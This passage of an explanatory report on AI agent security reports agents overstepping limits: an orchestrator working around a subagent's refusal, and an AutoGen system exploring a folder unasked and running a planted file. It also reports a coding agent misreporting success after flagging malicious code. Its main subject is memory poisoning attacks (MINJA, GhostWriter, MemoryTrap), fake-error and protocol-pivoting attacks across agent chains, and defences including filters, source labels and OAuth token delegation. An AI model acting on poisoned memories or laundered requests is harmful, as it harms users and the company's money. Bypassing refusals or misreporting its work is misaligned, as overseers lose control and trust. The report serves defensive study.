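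The attacker does nothing after the first stage. An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, but here the genuine customer's question causes the agent to retrieve it from memory. Deleting the email leaves the memory entry in place, because the entry is a separate piece of text, often worded differently and with no link to the email.

### How often one entry comes back

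Suppose the agent handles 200 more tickets, each in its own session, and has a 5% chance of retrieving the poisoned entry in each. The expected number of retrievals is 200 × 0.05 = 10. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the agent never retrieves the entry is 0.95^200, or about 0.004%.

Retrieval does no harm unless the agent acts on what it retrieves, and nothing can be retrieved unless the agent stored it first. A fuller estimate is

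expected harmful actions = w × S × r × u

Here w is the chance that the agent stores the hostile text, S is the number of later sessions, r is the chance that it retrieves the text in each session, and u is the chance that it acts on the text after retrieving it. If w is 50% and u is 60%, one email leads on average to 0.5 × 200 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 harmful drafts. Without memory, the same email could have spoiled only the reply to its own ticket.

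The 5% is an assumption, and real retrieval rates depend heavily on the topic of the request. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories and then tested six models in new conversations. A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the new request was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the request was unrelated.

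The models were also much more likely to take a harmful action based on a retrieved memory when the memory was relevant to the ticket (42% to 89% of retrievals) than when it was not (0% to 17%). An attacker would therefore do best to pick a topic that comes up every day, such as late parcels for a support agent.

### Early attacks on memory

The first well-known experiments gave the attacker more access than a stranger with an email account has. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker could place records directly in the store. The method finds a short trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve the poisoned records whenever the phrase appears in a request. The researchers tested it on three agents and didn't need to retrain any model. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), AgentPoison succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned.

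*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that requires no direct access to an agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves all users' questions and answers as examples for later use. In a hospital, the attacker might ask about patient A and add a chain of plausible reasoning that leads to patient B's record number. The agent repeats the reasoning in its answer and stores it. The attacker then repeats the question, leaving out more of the added text each time, until the agent supplies the false link by itself. A doctor who later asks about patient A can receive patient B's data.

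MINJA reported that the agent stored the poisoned record more than 95% of the time, and that the full attack worked more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Both figures come from tests in which the memory held few genuine records, a condition that later turned out to matter a great deal.

### Poisoning through ordinary content

In 2026 several groups tested attacks in which the attacker can only send an email or publish a document. Their results are hard to compare directly because each group counted success differently.

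| Study | Agent or model | Poisoned text stored | Effect in later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | About 98% | About 60%, after a request chosen to match the entry |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues | HERMES | 67% | 65% of stored entries |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | GPT-5.5, false preferences and beliefs | 99.8% | 54% of retrieved entries, related requests |
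| Pulipaka and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, false preferences and beliefs | 64% | 69% of retrieved entries, related requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of all later tasks |

The experiment closest to the support agent tested GhostWriter, an attack that Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They gave office assistants a simulated week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then sent one poisoned email or invitation in each of 16 scenarios. One email claimed that a colleague had a new address, and the assistant later sent the colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers reworded each message to resemble the request they expected the user to make, without seeing the agent's memory or search software.

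The rewording probably explains much of the success. Torres and colleagues also tried a standard injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as the reworded one, but acted on it in later sessions at most 17% of the time, because their searches seldom returned it. An injection therefore has to match later searches as well as influence the model.

The memory's design matters as much as the attacker's wording. Dash and colleagues ran HERMES and OpenClaw on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with 3,240 poisoned test cases. HERMES saves information more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Attacks succeeded completely about 43% of the time against HERMES and 5% against OpenClaw, based on multiplying the storage and later-use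 rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Some test cases gave the model the hostile text directly, labeled as external, so the rates might differ in real use.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, 500 about the assistant's behaviour in conversation and 200 about its actions with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of the behavioural memories but 6.5% of those meant to trigger actions, while GPT-5.5 stored over 90% of both. GPT-5.5's rate fell when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant, so the software around the model accounts for part of this difference.

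They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude stored the false memory in 24 cases each, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these results confirm that real products have this weakness but don't measure how common it is.

### When memory already holds genuine records

An agent that has worked for months is harder to poison than a new one. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent, using 50 versions of the attacker's text. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. When the memory held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67%. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 53%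 to zero.

The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the search tended to return the genuine records about the patient instead of the poisoned ones. Llama still accepted the poisoned text almost every time, but followed the correct examples beside it. The test used one pair of patients, one question and two old models, so it shows that genuine records can help, but not how much protection a company should expect from them.

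In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale. They chained AgentDojo tasks into long series of sessions, added one poisoned tool result, and followed its effects through five memory systems. In some runs they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Every system then retrieved the poisoned text less often, and the agents carried out the attacker's goal in only 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. In Letta, which keeps a small core of important memories always in view, retrieval fell from 56% to 8% of later sessions and the attack never worked.

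An attack that succeeds in few tasks can still affect many runs. In Memora, the worst-affected system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs.

Differences between the tests help reconcile these results with the 60% for GhostWriter. Torres and colleagues asked only the question that their poisoned entry was written to answer, while Yang and colleagues gave the agent ordinary tasks, most of which had little to do with the entry. The support agent's memory would hold many genuine records about late parcels, which should crowd out a false one. An attacker could get round this by choosing a subject with few records, such as a courier the company has just started using.

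### Planted recommendations and MemoryTrap

Businesses already try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. Many were embedded in website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

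All 31 were real businesses, and none of the prompts was an attempt to steal anything. The findings show that companies want to plant memories, but Microsoft counted only attempts and didn't measure how many changed a memory or how many users have a planted one. Its researchers say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurs in Copilot.

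Cisco found a more serious weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps notes in files named MEMORY.md, and the version Cisco tested loaded their first 200 lines into the system prompt. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a code repository from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the repository needed, and the user agreed. The package manager normally lets packages run scripts during installation, and one package's script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine.

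The script also changed Claude Code's settings so that the attacker's text entered the context before every prompt, and it turned the memory feature back on at each launch in case the user had disabled it. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it directly in the shared source code and gave no warning. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem.

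Cisco's researchers named the flaw MemoryTrap, as one of them explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning among its top ten risks for agents. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any script running as that user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

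Anthropic has a point, because an attacker who can run a script on a developer's machine can already steal files or install other malware. But memory also gave the attacker a lasting influence on the agent's advice, which the developer might carry into code that other people use. A security team that found and deleted the malicious package could easily miss that influence.

### Filtering what the agent stores

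Filters for ordinary prompt injection are a poor defence against memory poisoning, because a false fact needn't contain any instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained an obvious command or a repeated message, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. In tests by Torres and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 85% of bluntly worded attack emails but only 6% of polite ones. The three filters that Dash and colleagues retrained to detect memory poisoning still missed 38% to 52% of attacks.

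A company can also instruct the model not to form memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such an instruction, which cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false behavioural memories from 99.8% to 1.2%. The rate rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted to the instruction. For Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Adding markers around outside text to a simpler instruction kept Kimi's rate to 3.0% under an adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate was 56.4%.

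The refined instruction didn't stop the models from saving facts when users directly asked them to. That is reassuring for a personal assistant, but the support agent's memory comes mostly from customers' emails, so an instruction to save nothing from outside text would leave it with almost nothing to save.

AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, judges each proposed memory instead of the email it came from. In its middle setting, a language model rates the entry from 0 to 1 on usefulness (u), the reliability of the information (r), how far its type can direct behaviour (t), and how well the system can identify its origin (o). Ordinary software then calculates

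U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and stores the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the software rejects it. The courier's false address counts as contact information, with t = 0.1, so V is only 0.08. If the model considers the address essential for future tickets, U is at least 0.6 and the software stores it.

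This may help explain why the middle setting still admitted 70% to 84% of poisoned entries with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest setting tests directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, and uses a second model to check whether the email has manipulated the first. It admitted 15% on average with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the longer checklist poorly.

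Torres and colleagues also tested a screen that checks entries again on retrieval. Together with the strictest setting, it brought the success rate of complete attacks below 12% on average, or 20% with Llama. The agent lost little usefulness in their test. For most models, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones dropped by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each memory needs extra model calls, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. The 12 injection defences described earlier also looked strong until they were attacked by someone who knew about them.

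Approval by a person has a similar weakness. An employee would probably reject an entry that tells the agent to copy a stranger on every email, but "the courier's claims page has moved" looks like routine information. To find out whether it is true, the employee would have to check with the courier, and few companies will do that for every note an agent makes. An approval step inside the agent would also have missed the attack on Claude Code, because the installation script changed the memory files without going through the agent.

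### Source labels

A filter that judges trust from an entry's wording rewards attackers who write confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* therefore proposes to cap trust by source:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

An address stored from a stranger's email can never be trusted more than any other email from a stranger, however convincing the message is. The same limit has to apply to anything derived from the email, such as a summary. CaMeL tracks the origin of each value in a similar way, but only within one task, whereas an agent's memory needs that tracking to last for months.

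Source labels are hard to keep accurate. Memory software merges and rewrites entries, and a language model can't reliably identify which part of its context a fact came from, so ordinary software has to record the source before the model reads the text. Even a correct label can mislead. The prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons arrive in the user's input box, so a system that labels text by channel would mark the advertiser's words as the user's.

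Nearly everything in the support agent's memory comes from customers, so it can't ignore every entry with a low trust score. The score would have to limit how the agent uses the entry. For example, the agent could use a note from an email to recall that a customer has complained before, but not as the source of a web address or bank account for a reply.

### Separate memories and expiry dates

MINJA depends on many people sharing one memory. If each customer's notes are separate, a false entry planted by one customer can't appear in another's ticket, and the courier attack fails even if nobody recognises it. Separating the notes is probably the most valuable control for the support agent, because ordinary software can enforce it.

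Keeping a separate memory for each user doesn't protect a personal assistant that reads outside content for a single user, because GhostWriter and the attacks by Pulipaka and colleagues poison the victim's own memory. Separation also prevents agents from applying what they learn in one case to another. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues point out that hospital staff share the agent's memory because one clinician's earlier query helps the next. A support agent with separate notes for each customer would have to work out the fix for the same faulty kettle every time, unless staff maintained a shared list of known problems.

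Expiry reduces S, the number of later sessions that an entry can affect. If the company deletes entries after 20 sessions instead of 200, the expected number of retrievals falls from 10 to one. Expiry also removes genuine notes, including those about customers who write twice a year. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues propose a gradual version in which an entry's trust score declines with age and the agent ignores entries below a threshold. They found the threshold difficult to set, because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

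An expiry date also fails if the agent renews the false information by using it. When the support agent sends a customer to the false claims page, it may store that reply as a new record with a new date.

### Review and rollback

Microsoft recommends that users review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which they can do in Copilot's settings. It admits that people may not realise anything is wrong or know where to look. Users can realistically review a short list of personal preferences, but a company can't expect its staff to read thousands of support records.

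Deleting the original entry may not be enough either, because the attack can continue through copies that the agent has made. Yang and colleagues traced whether each retrieved piece of poisoned text was the original entry or a copy. With ordinary attack texts, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text included at least one copy, depending on the memory system. With texts optimised for each system, the share was 37% to 63%.

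*Rollback* means restoring the whole memory to a version saved before the attack, which also removes copies of the false entry. The company has to know when the false entry arrived, and it loses every genuine note made since then. It also has to restore any settings the attacker changed. In Cisco's attack, the changed settings would have fed the attacker's text back to the agent even after someone had cleaned the memory files.

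Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies should govern agents' memory as strictly as passwords and user identities. For the support agent, this would mean recording which ticket produced each entry and which later drafts used it. If someone discovers the false courier address, staff can delete everything derived from that ticket, keep the other notes, and warn the customers who received the link.

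## How instructions and errors spread between agents

On its own, the support agent can write a bad draft but can't spend money. The company now connects it to a billing agent with access to the payment system. When a customer wants a refund, the support agent writes a request, the billing agent prepares the payment, and an employee confirms it with a click. A stranger's email can now influence a payment, even though the billing agent never reads the inbox.

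### Who passes what to whom

A *delegation chain* is the sequence from a user through one or more agents to the system that finally acts. Here it runs from the support team through the two agents to the payment system. The ways developers arrange agents differ mainly in who decides which agent acts next.

| Arrangement | Who decides what happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and subagents | One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and gives each part to a subagent | The support agent hands refunds to the billing agent |
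| Fixed sequence | The developer, in advance | One agent sorts emails, the next looks up orders, a third drafts replies |
| Peers | Any agent can ask another for help | The support agent and a stock agent consult each other |
| Agents of different organisations | Each organisation controls only its own agent | The support agent asks the courier's agent where a parcel is |

An orchestrator sends task text to its subagents and receives their results. If the agents share a memory, all of them can retrieve a poisoned note that one of them stored. A subagent may act with its own credentials or with those the orchestrator gives it.

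*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes *data*, the content that agents produce, from *metadata*, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses the metadata to choose its next step, so a false error message can redirect the whole system.

Developers increasingly use standard protocols for these exchanges. MCP connects an agent to its tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, points out that the application running an agent controls its MCP connections, whereas A2A deliberately hides a remote agent's inner workings. The company therefore can't check what the courier's agent does with a customer's address once the agent has it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that A2A's designers focused mainly on coordination, not on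 hostile participants.

A remote agent may also be malicious from the start. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, by Cohen, describes attacks in which a user installs such an agent, which then steals data and spreads to other parts of an A2A system while everything looks normal to the user.

### From the support agent to the billing agent

An attack on the refund process could work like this.

1. **Entry.** A stranger emails the public inbox about a faulty kettle. The email is worded so that it reads as though a manager has already agreed to a refund to a new account.
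2. **Restatement.** The support agent summarises the ticket and writes a request to the billing agent: refund £90 for this order to this account, manager's approval given.
3. **Acceptance.** The billing agent's instructions tell it to process approved refunds from the support agent. The request comes from the right sender in the usual format, so it prepares the payment.
4. **Confirmation.** The employee sees a one-line summary of an approved refund and clicks.
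5. **Report.** The billing agent reports success, and the support agent drafts a polite reply to the stranger.

The damage happens at the second stage, where the request states as fact what the email contained only as a stranger's claim, that a manager had approved the refund. Triedman and colleagues call this "laundering", because the attacker's request now looks like the output of a trusted agent. Both agents become confused deputies, and the billing agent does so while following the company's instructions exactly.

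An injection filter in front of the billing agent would probably not help, because the support agent has removed whatever was odd about the original wording, and the filter would receive a short, ordinary business request. The employee has the same problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a list of threats compiled with the help of generative AI and checked by a specialist, warns that an approval screen may show what the first agent intends but not what the later agents will do. In the refund example, the screen doesn't show where the approval came from.

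Hostile text can also travel upward. A subagent that reads a malicious document may report the document's contents to the orchestrator, which then instructs more powerful subagents.

### Experiments on hijacked systems

Triedman and colleagues tested that upward route. They set up three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. Most of the systems had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The user made a harmless request, such as asking to see the contents of a file or web page.

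The content included a fake error message that presented running some code as necessary to open the file. The reading agent reported the error, and the orchestrator, trying to complete the user's request, told another agent to run the code. The code would have given the attacker control of the machine, but the researchers intercepted and counted the attempts. They used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

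The results varied widely with the model and the framework. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| System | Web page, GPT-4o | Web page, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Local file, GPT-4o | Local file, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 33% | 97% | 3% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 38% | 95% | 20% |
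| AutoGen, fixed sequence | 73% | 60% | 87% | 0% |
| Crew AI | 62% | Not tested | 68% | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0% |

The paper reports that the web page attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. The AutoGen part of that range looks like an error, because the paper seems to have swapped its averages for web pages and local files. For individual models, the web page attack on AutoGen succeeded about 67% to 77% of the time.

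Systems built on GPT-4o never ran this kind of malicious code when the user asked for it outright, and they explicitly refused 72% of the time. But they ran it in most of the web page tests when the request arrived as a step towards finishing a harmless job. Using a fixed sequence of agents, with no orchestrator choosing the next one, offered no protection either.

The researchers combined GPT-4o and the smaller, less capable GPT-4o-mini in different roles in Crew AI. Attacks to steal personal data succeeded more often when GPT-4o was the orchestrator, whichever model the subagents used, probably because it was better at completing several steps in a row.

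Triedman and colleagues' experiment shows that text disguised as a status report can work where a blunt command fails. They present this as a new kind of attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because three older injection texts succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the older texts were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues have since shown that tests with fixed texts badly underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. A fake error message planted in a web page also fits the usual definition of indirect injection.

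It also doesn't show how much of the risk came from having several agents. The researchers compared the attacks with harmless tasks, direct requests and older injections, but not with a single agent that had all the same tools. Such an agent might have run the code just as often. The models also date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, many of which resist injection much better.

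Other early experiments studied text that copies itself from agent to agent. Triedman and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari (2024), in which a self-copying injection led systems built on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. They also cite Cohen and colleagues (2025), who sent a similar text through a simulated company's email assistants. Its success depended on the model and on how each assistant searched its stored mail.

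### Protocol pivoting

More recent work looks at systems that use several protocols at once. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes an attack he calls *protocol pivoting*, in which an attacker gains influence through one protocol and uses it to act through another. His account has four steps, which the support agent could follow like this:

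1. A hostile instruction enters content that the agent reads, such as an email about a lost parcel.
2. The instruction causes the agent to call an MCP tool on one of the company's internal services, and the tool returns order details that the stranger shouldn't have.
3. The agent delegates a task based on those details to the billing agent over A2A, and the billing agent gives the task the same trust it gives the support agent.
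4. The billing agent negotiates with an outside service, such as the courier's claims agent, under the support agent's identity.

Each step can look legitimate to a control that monitors only one protocol. The MCP tool receives a call from an authorised agent, and the billing agent receives a task from a known agent. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, also describes the reverse route, in which a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to MCP tools.

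In October, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* that Syed had demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the US federal government and others. In the attacks it describes, one agent passes hostile text to another as an ordinary task, and the second agent carries out a command it might have rejected from an outsider. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Both companies have fixed the flaws.

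Google's tool could follow a redirect to an internal network address without properly checking it. This is a familiar kind of web vulnerability, and the score rates only that flaw, not a complete attack through several agents. Syed's document is also more cautious than the headlines. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and it describes pivoting as an area for further analysis. It gives no success rate for the four steps, and the tests it reports of Syed's scanning tool used purpose-built examples, not production systems.

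Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection. He is right about the cause, because Syed's sequence starts with an ordinary indirect injection and can't continue if that fails. The broader idea isn't new either. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, had already described in March how an injected agent lets attackers move between otherwise isolated systems without stealing a password. In the same month, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examined the weak points where a system translates one agent protocol into another. Syed acknowledges related work on pivoting within MCP and limits his subject to movement between protocols.

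The name is still useful for deciding what to test. A company could examine its MCP tools and its A2A connections separately, find both acceptable, and never test what happens when a hostile email passes through both. The Agentic AI Foundation reports a similar concern from engineers at Adobe and Google, who described the boundary between A2A and MCP as a blind spot in production systems.

### How honest errors cascade

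A chain of agents can go wrong without an attacker, because later agents can do their jobs properly and still act on an earlier agent's mistake. Suppose a customer has two orders, a £9 descaler and a £90 kettle, and asks for a refund on the descaler. The support agent gives the billing agent the kettle's order number by mistake. The billing agent looks up the order, finds a genuine £90 payment and refunds it. The support agent then saves a note that the kettle was returned, and a stock agent adds one kettle to the inventory because of it.

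Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation and the next retrieves the wrong person's account. They argue that splitting the work removes a check that a single agent could have made. An agent that still has the conversation in its context window might notice that the account doesn't match it, but the second agent receives only the ID, which looks valid.

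Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, explain that testing agents one at a time misses errors that spread, because an error can surface several steps away from the agent that made it, and every agent in between may pass its own tests. They propose recording which agents depend on which, so that a failure in one automatically blocks those that use its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The simulation tests the blocking rule, so it doesn't measure how often real errors spread that far.

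Attacks and honest errors spread through the same connections between agents. An attacker chooses wording that will survive being summarised, targets the agent that can make payments, and can try again after a failure. An honest error has no target, and many errors end in a pointless lookup or an obviously silly reply. But errors can arise in any ticket, including those from customers who mean no harm, and an injection filter won't catch them because they contain no injection. Checking the refund against the original email would catch both the wrong order and the false approval, provided the check treats the email as a customer's claim.

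Some incidents involve both planted instructions and an agent's own error. In one of Triedman and colleagues' experiments, the user asked AutoGen to describe a harmless file. The system did so, then explored the rest of the folder without being asked, found a malicious file the researchers had planted, and ran it.

### Five agents with a 2% chance each

The number of agents matters because each one is another place where something can go wrong. If each of five agents has an independent 2% chance of being compromised over some period, the chance that at least one is compromised is

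1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 = 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. With ten agents it would be about 18%. The same formula gives the chance of at least one honest error in a chain of five steps that each go wrong 2% of the time.

Independence is a poor assumption for agents that share a model or pass each other text, but dropping it makes little difference to the upper end of this estimate. If each of the five agents has a 2% overall chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is between 2% and 10%, the sum of the five chances. It is 2% if the agents are always compromised together, for example because they all run the same model and read the same email, but then the attacker gets all five at once.

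Assuming independence understates how often several agents fail together. If the support agent and the billing agent were independent, both would be compromised with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or once in 2,500 periods. If a compromised support agent steers the billing agent half the time, the probability becomes 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, or 25 times higher. The 50% is invented, but any company with such a chain could measure the real figure by testing its own system.

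Passing text between agents can also raise the billing agent's risk above 2%, because a figure measured on that agent alone leaves out the hostile requests it would receive from other agents. A provider's update to the underlying model can change every agent's risk on the same day. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that this may happen without the company changing anything.

The formula also treats all agents alike. An agent that reads the public inbox is far more exposed than one that receives only order numbers, and a compromised billing agent costs far more than a compromised spelling checker. A company could add three harmless agents and see the 9.6% rise, even though the money it stands to lose would hardly change.

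### When another agent catches the problem

Adding an agent can also lower the risk, if its job is to check the others. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of attacks through MCP servers, notes that an agent working in a single loop lacks the "verification gates" of multi-agent designs. In the refund example, a checking agent could compare each request with the original email and the payment record before the billing agent acts. If 2% of requests are bad and the checker catches 80% of those, the bad requests that get through make up 0.4% of all requests.

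The best measurements of this effect come from checks on single agents. The probe and classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, for example, stopped nearly all the browser attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.8. This shows that a second check can stop most attacks that the first model misses, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted to it. But these checkers are narrow models with one task each, so a general-purpose agent might not do as well when reviewing another agent's work.

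A checker that runs on the same model and reads the same summary is likely to make the same mistakes. Using a different model helps only partly, because attacks that beat one model often work on others, as Dziemian and colleagues found. Giving the checker different evidence is probably more effective. For example, a checker that looks for the manager's approval in the company's records doesn't need to judge whether the email is convincing.

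The checker also needs the power to stop the action. In several of Triedman and colleagues' Crew AI experiments, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen experiment, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. The orchestrator treated the refusal as another obstacle to completing the user's task, and the other agents allowed it to work around that refusal.

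## Controls for delegation chains

In the refund attack, the billing agent had information about which agent sent the request, but not about whose authority that agent was using or whether that person could approve such a refund. Before sending money, the payment system has to establish who asked, which agent is acting and what the person permitted. It can't rely on the wording of the request, so companies send this information separately, in a record that ordinary software issues and checks.

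### Access tokens

The usual record is an *access token*, data that the agent's harness attaches to each request. Many companies issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password. An *authorization server*, which the company trusts, determines what to grant and issues the token. A typical token contains a *subject*, the person whose authority is in use; *scopes*, short labels for permitted actions, such as `refunds:create`; an *audience*, the system that should accept the token; and an *expiry* time. If the audience is wrong or the token has expired, the payment system rejects the request, regardless of what the model wrote.

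Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which, like train tickets, work for anyone who holds them. A thief who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires, but only within its scopes and at its audience. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common alternative of giving an agent a fixed API key for months, because such keys carry no identity and are hard to replace. It also requires companies to keep every credential out of the language model's reach. An injected instruction then can't make the model reveal a token, but it can still make the model propose a refund, and the harness will attach the token to that request.

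### Acting as the user or for the user

An agent can use an employee's authority in two ways, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) calls impersonation and delegation. This internet standard, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is for swapping one token for another.

With *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that identifies only the employee, so the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's request from one the employee made. With *delegation*, the token identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them.

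Delegation is a better choice than impersonation for agents that handle money. With impersonation, the payment system can't distinguish agents from people, so it can't apply a lower refund limit to agents. After a theft, the payment records would also attribute the transactions to an employee who may not have been working at the time. Impersonation is easier to add to older systems, which already support employee accounts, and the company can still restrict the token's scope and lifetime.

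### The refund in two tokens

Under RFC 8693, the refund could go through the chain like this.

1. An employee signs in and lets the support agent request refunds. The authorization server issues a token with the employee as subject, the support agent as *actor* (the party using the authority) and the billing agent as audience.
2. The support agent sends its refund request to the billing agent with this token attached.
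3. The billing agent can't use the token at the payment system, because the audience is wrong. It sends the token to the authorization server, along with a token that proves its own identity, and asks for one that the payment system will accept.
4. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one. The employee is still the subject, but the billing agent is now the actor, and the support agent moves into a nested field as the previous actor.
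5. The payment system checks the new token and pays.

The main fields of the second token look like this, with the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970:

```
{
  "sub": "employee27@shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791374460,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://billing-agent.shop.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://support-agent.shop.example"
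    }
  }
}
```

A third agent would add another layer, and the outermost layer always identifies the current actor. The standard makes the billing agent's own token in step 3 optional, but delegation requires it. Without that token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, and neither agent appears in the record.

A field called `may_act` can restrict who takes over next. If the first token lists the billing agent there, the authorization server can refuse to let anyone else exchange it. The server should also make every agent prove its identity before an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for new ones.

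Under the standard, a system that receives a token must base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's other main fields. The nested history of earlier actors is for information only, which limits its use for security. The payment system therefore can't refuse a refund on the grounds that an agent that reads public email was involved two steps back. A company that wants such a rule has to apply it at the authorization server, which handles the first token while the support agent is still the current actor.

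The token's subject field also doesn't fully identify who asked for the refund. It names the employee who authorised the support agent to request refunds, but whoever wrote the email asked for this one. If customers had to sign in to the shop's website to ask for a refund, the token could name the customer as its subject, and the agents could do only what that customer was entitled to do. An email address is much weaker evidence of identity than a sign-in, so the agents use an employee's authority to act on a request from somebody the company hasn't identified.

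### Narrowing permissions at each hop

Each agent in the chain should receive less authority than the one before it, or at most the same. The rule is

permissions passed on ⊆ permissions the sender holds ∩ permissions the subtask needs

The next agent gets only permissions that the sender has and the subtask needs. For a spending limit, it gets at most the smaller of the sender's limit and the amount the subtask needs.

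| Stage | Permitted actions | Limit per refund |
|---|---|---|
| The employee holds | Read customer records, read orders, create refunds | £200 |
| The support agent receives | Read orders, create refunds | £100 |
| The subtask needs | Create a refund on order 2081 | £90 |
| The billing agent receives | Create a refund on order 2081 | £90 |

If an email persuades the support agent to request £150, the overlap is still only £100, and the refund fails.

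RFC 8693 doesn't enforce this rule. It says the new token may be narrower than the old one and suggests scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but it leaves the decision to each company's policy. The company has to configure its authorization server to refuse any new token that is wider than the old one. It should also request a separate token for each system, because a token with several scopes and several audiences grants every scope at every audience. If the billing agent requests one token with `read` and `write` for both the order system and the payment system, it can change orders even if it only needs to read them.

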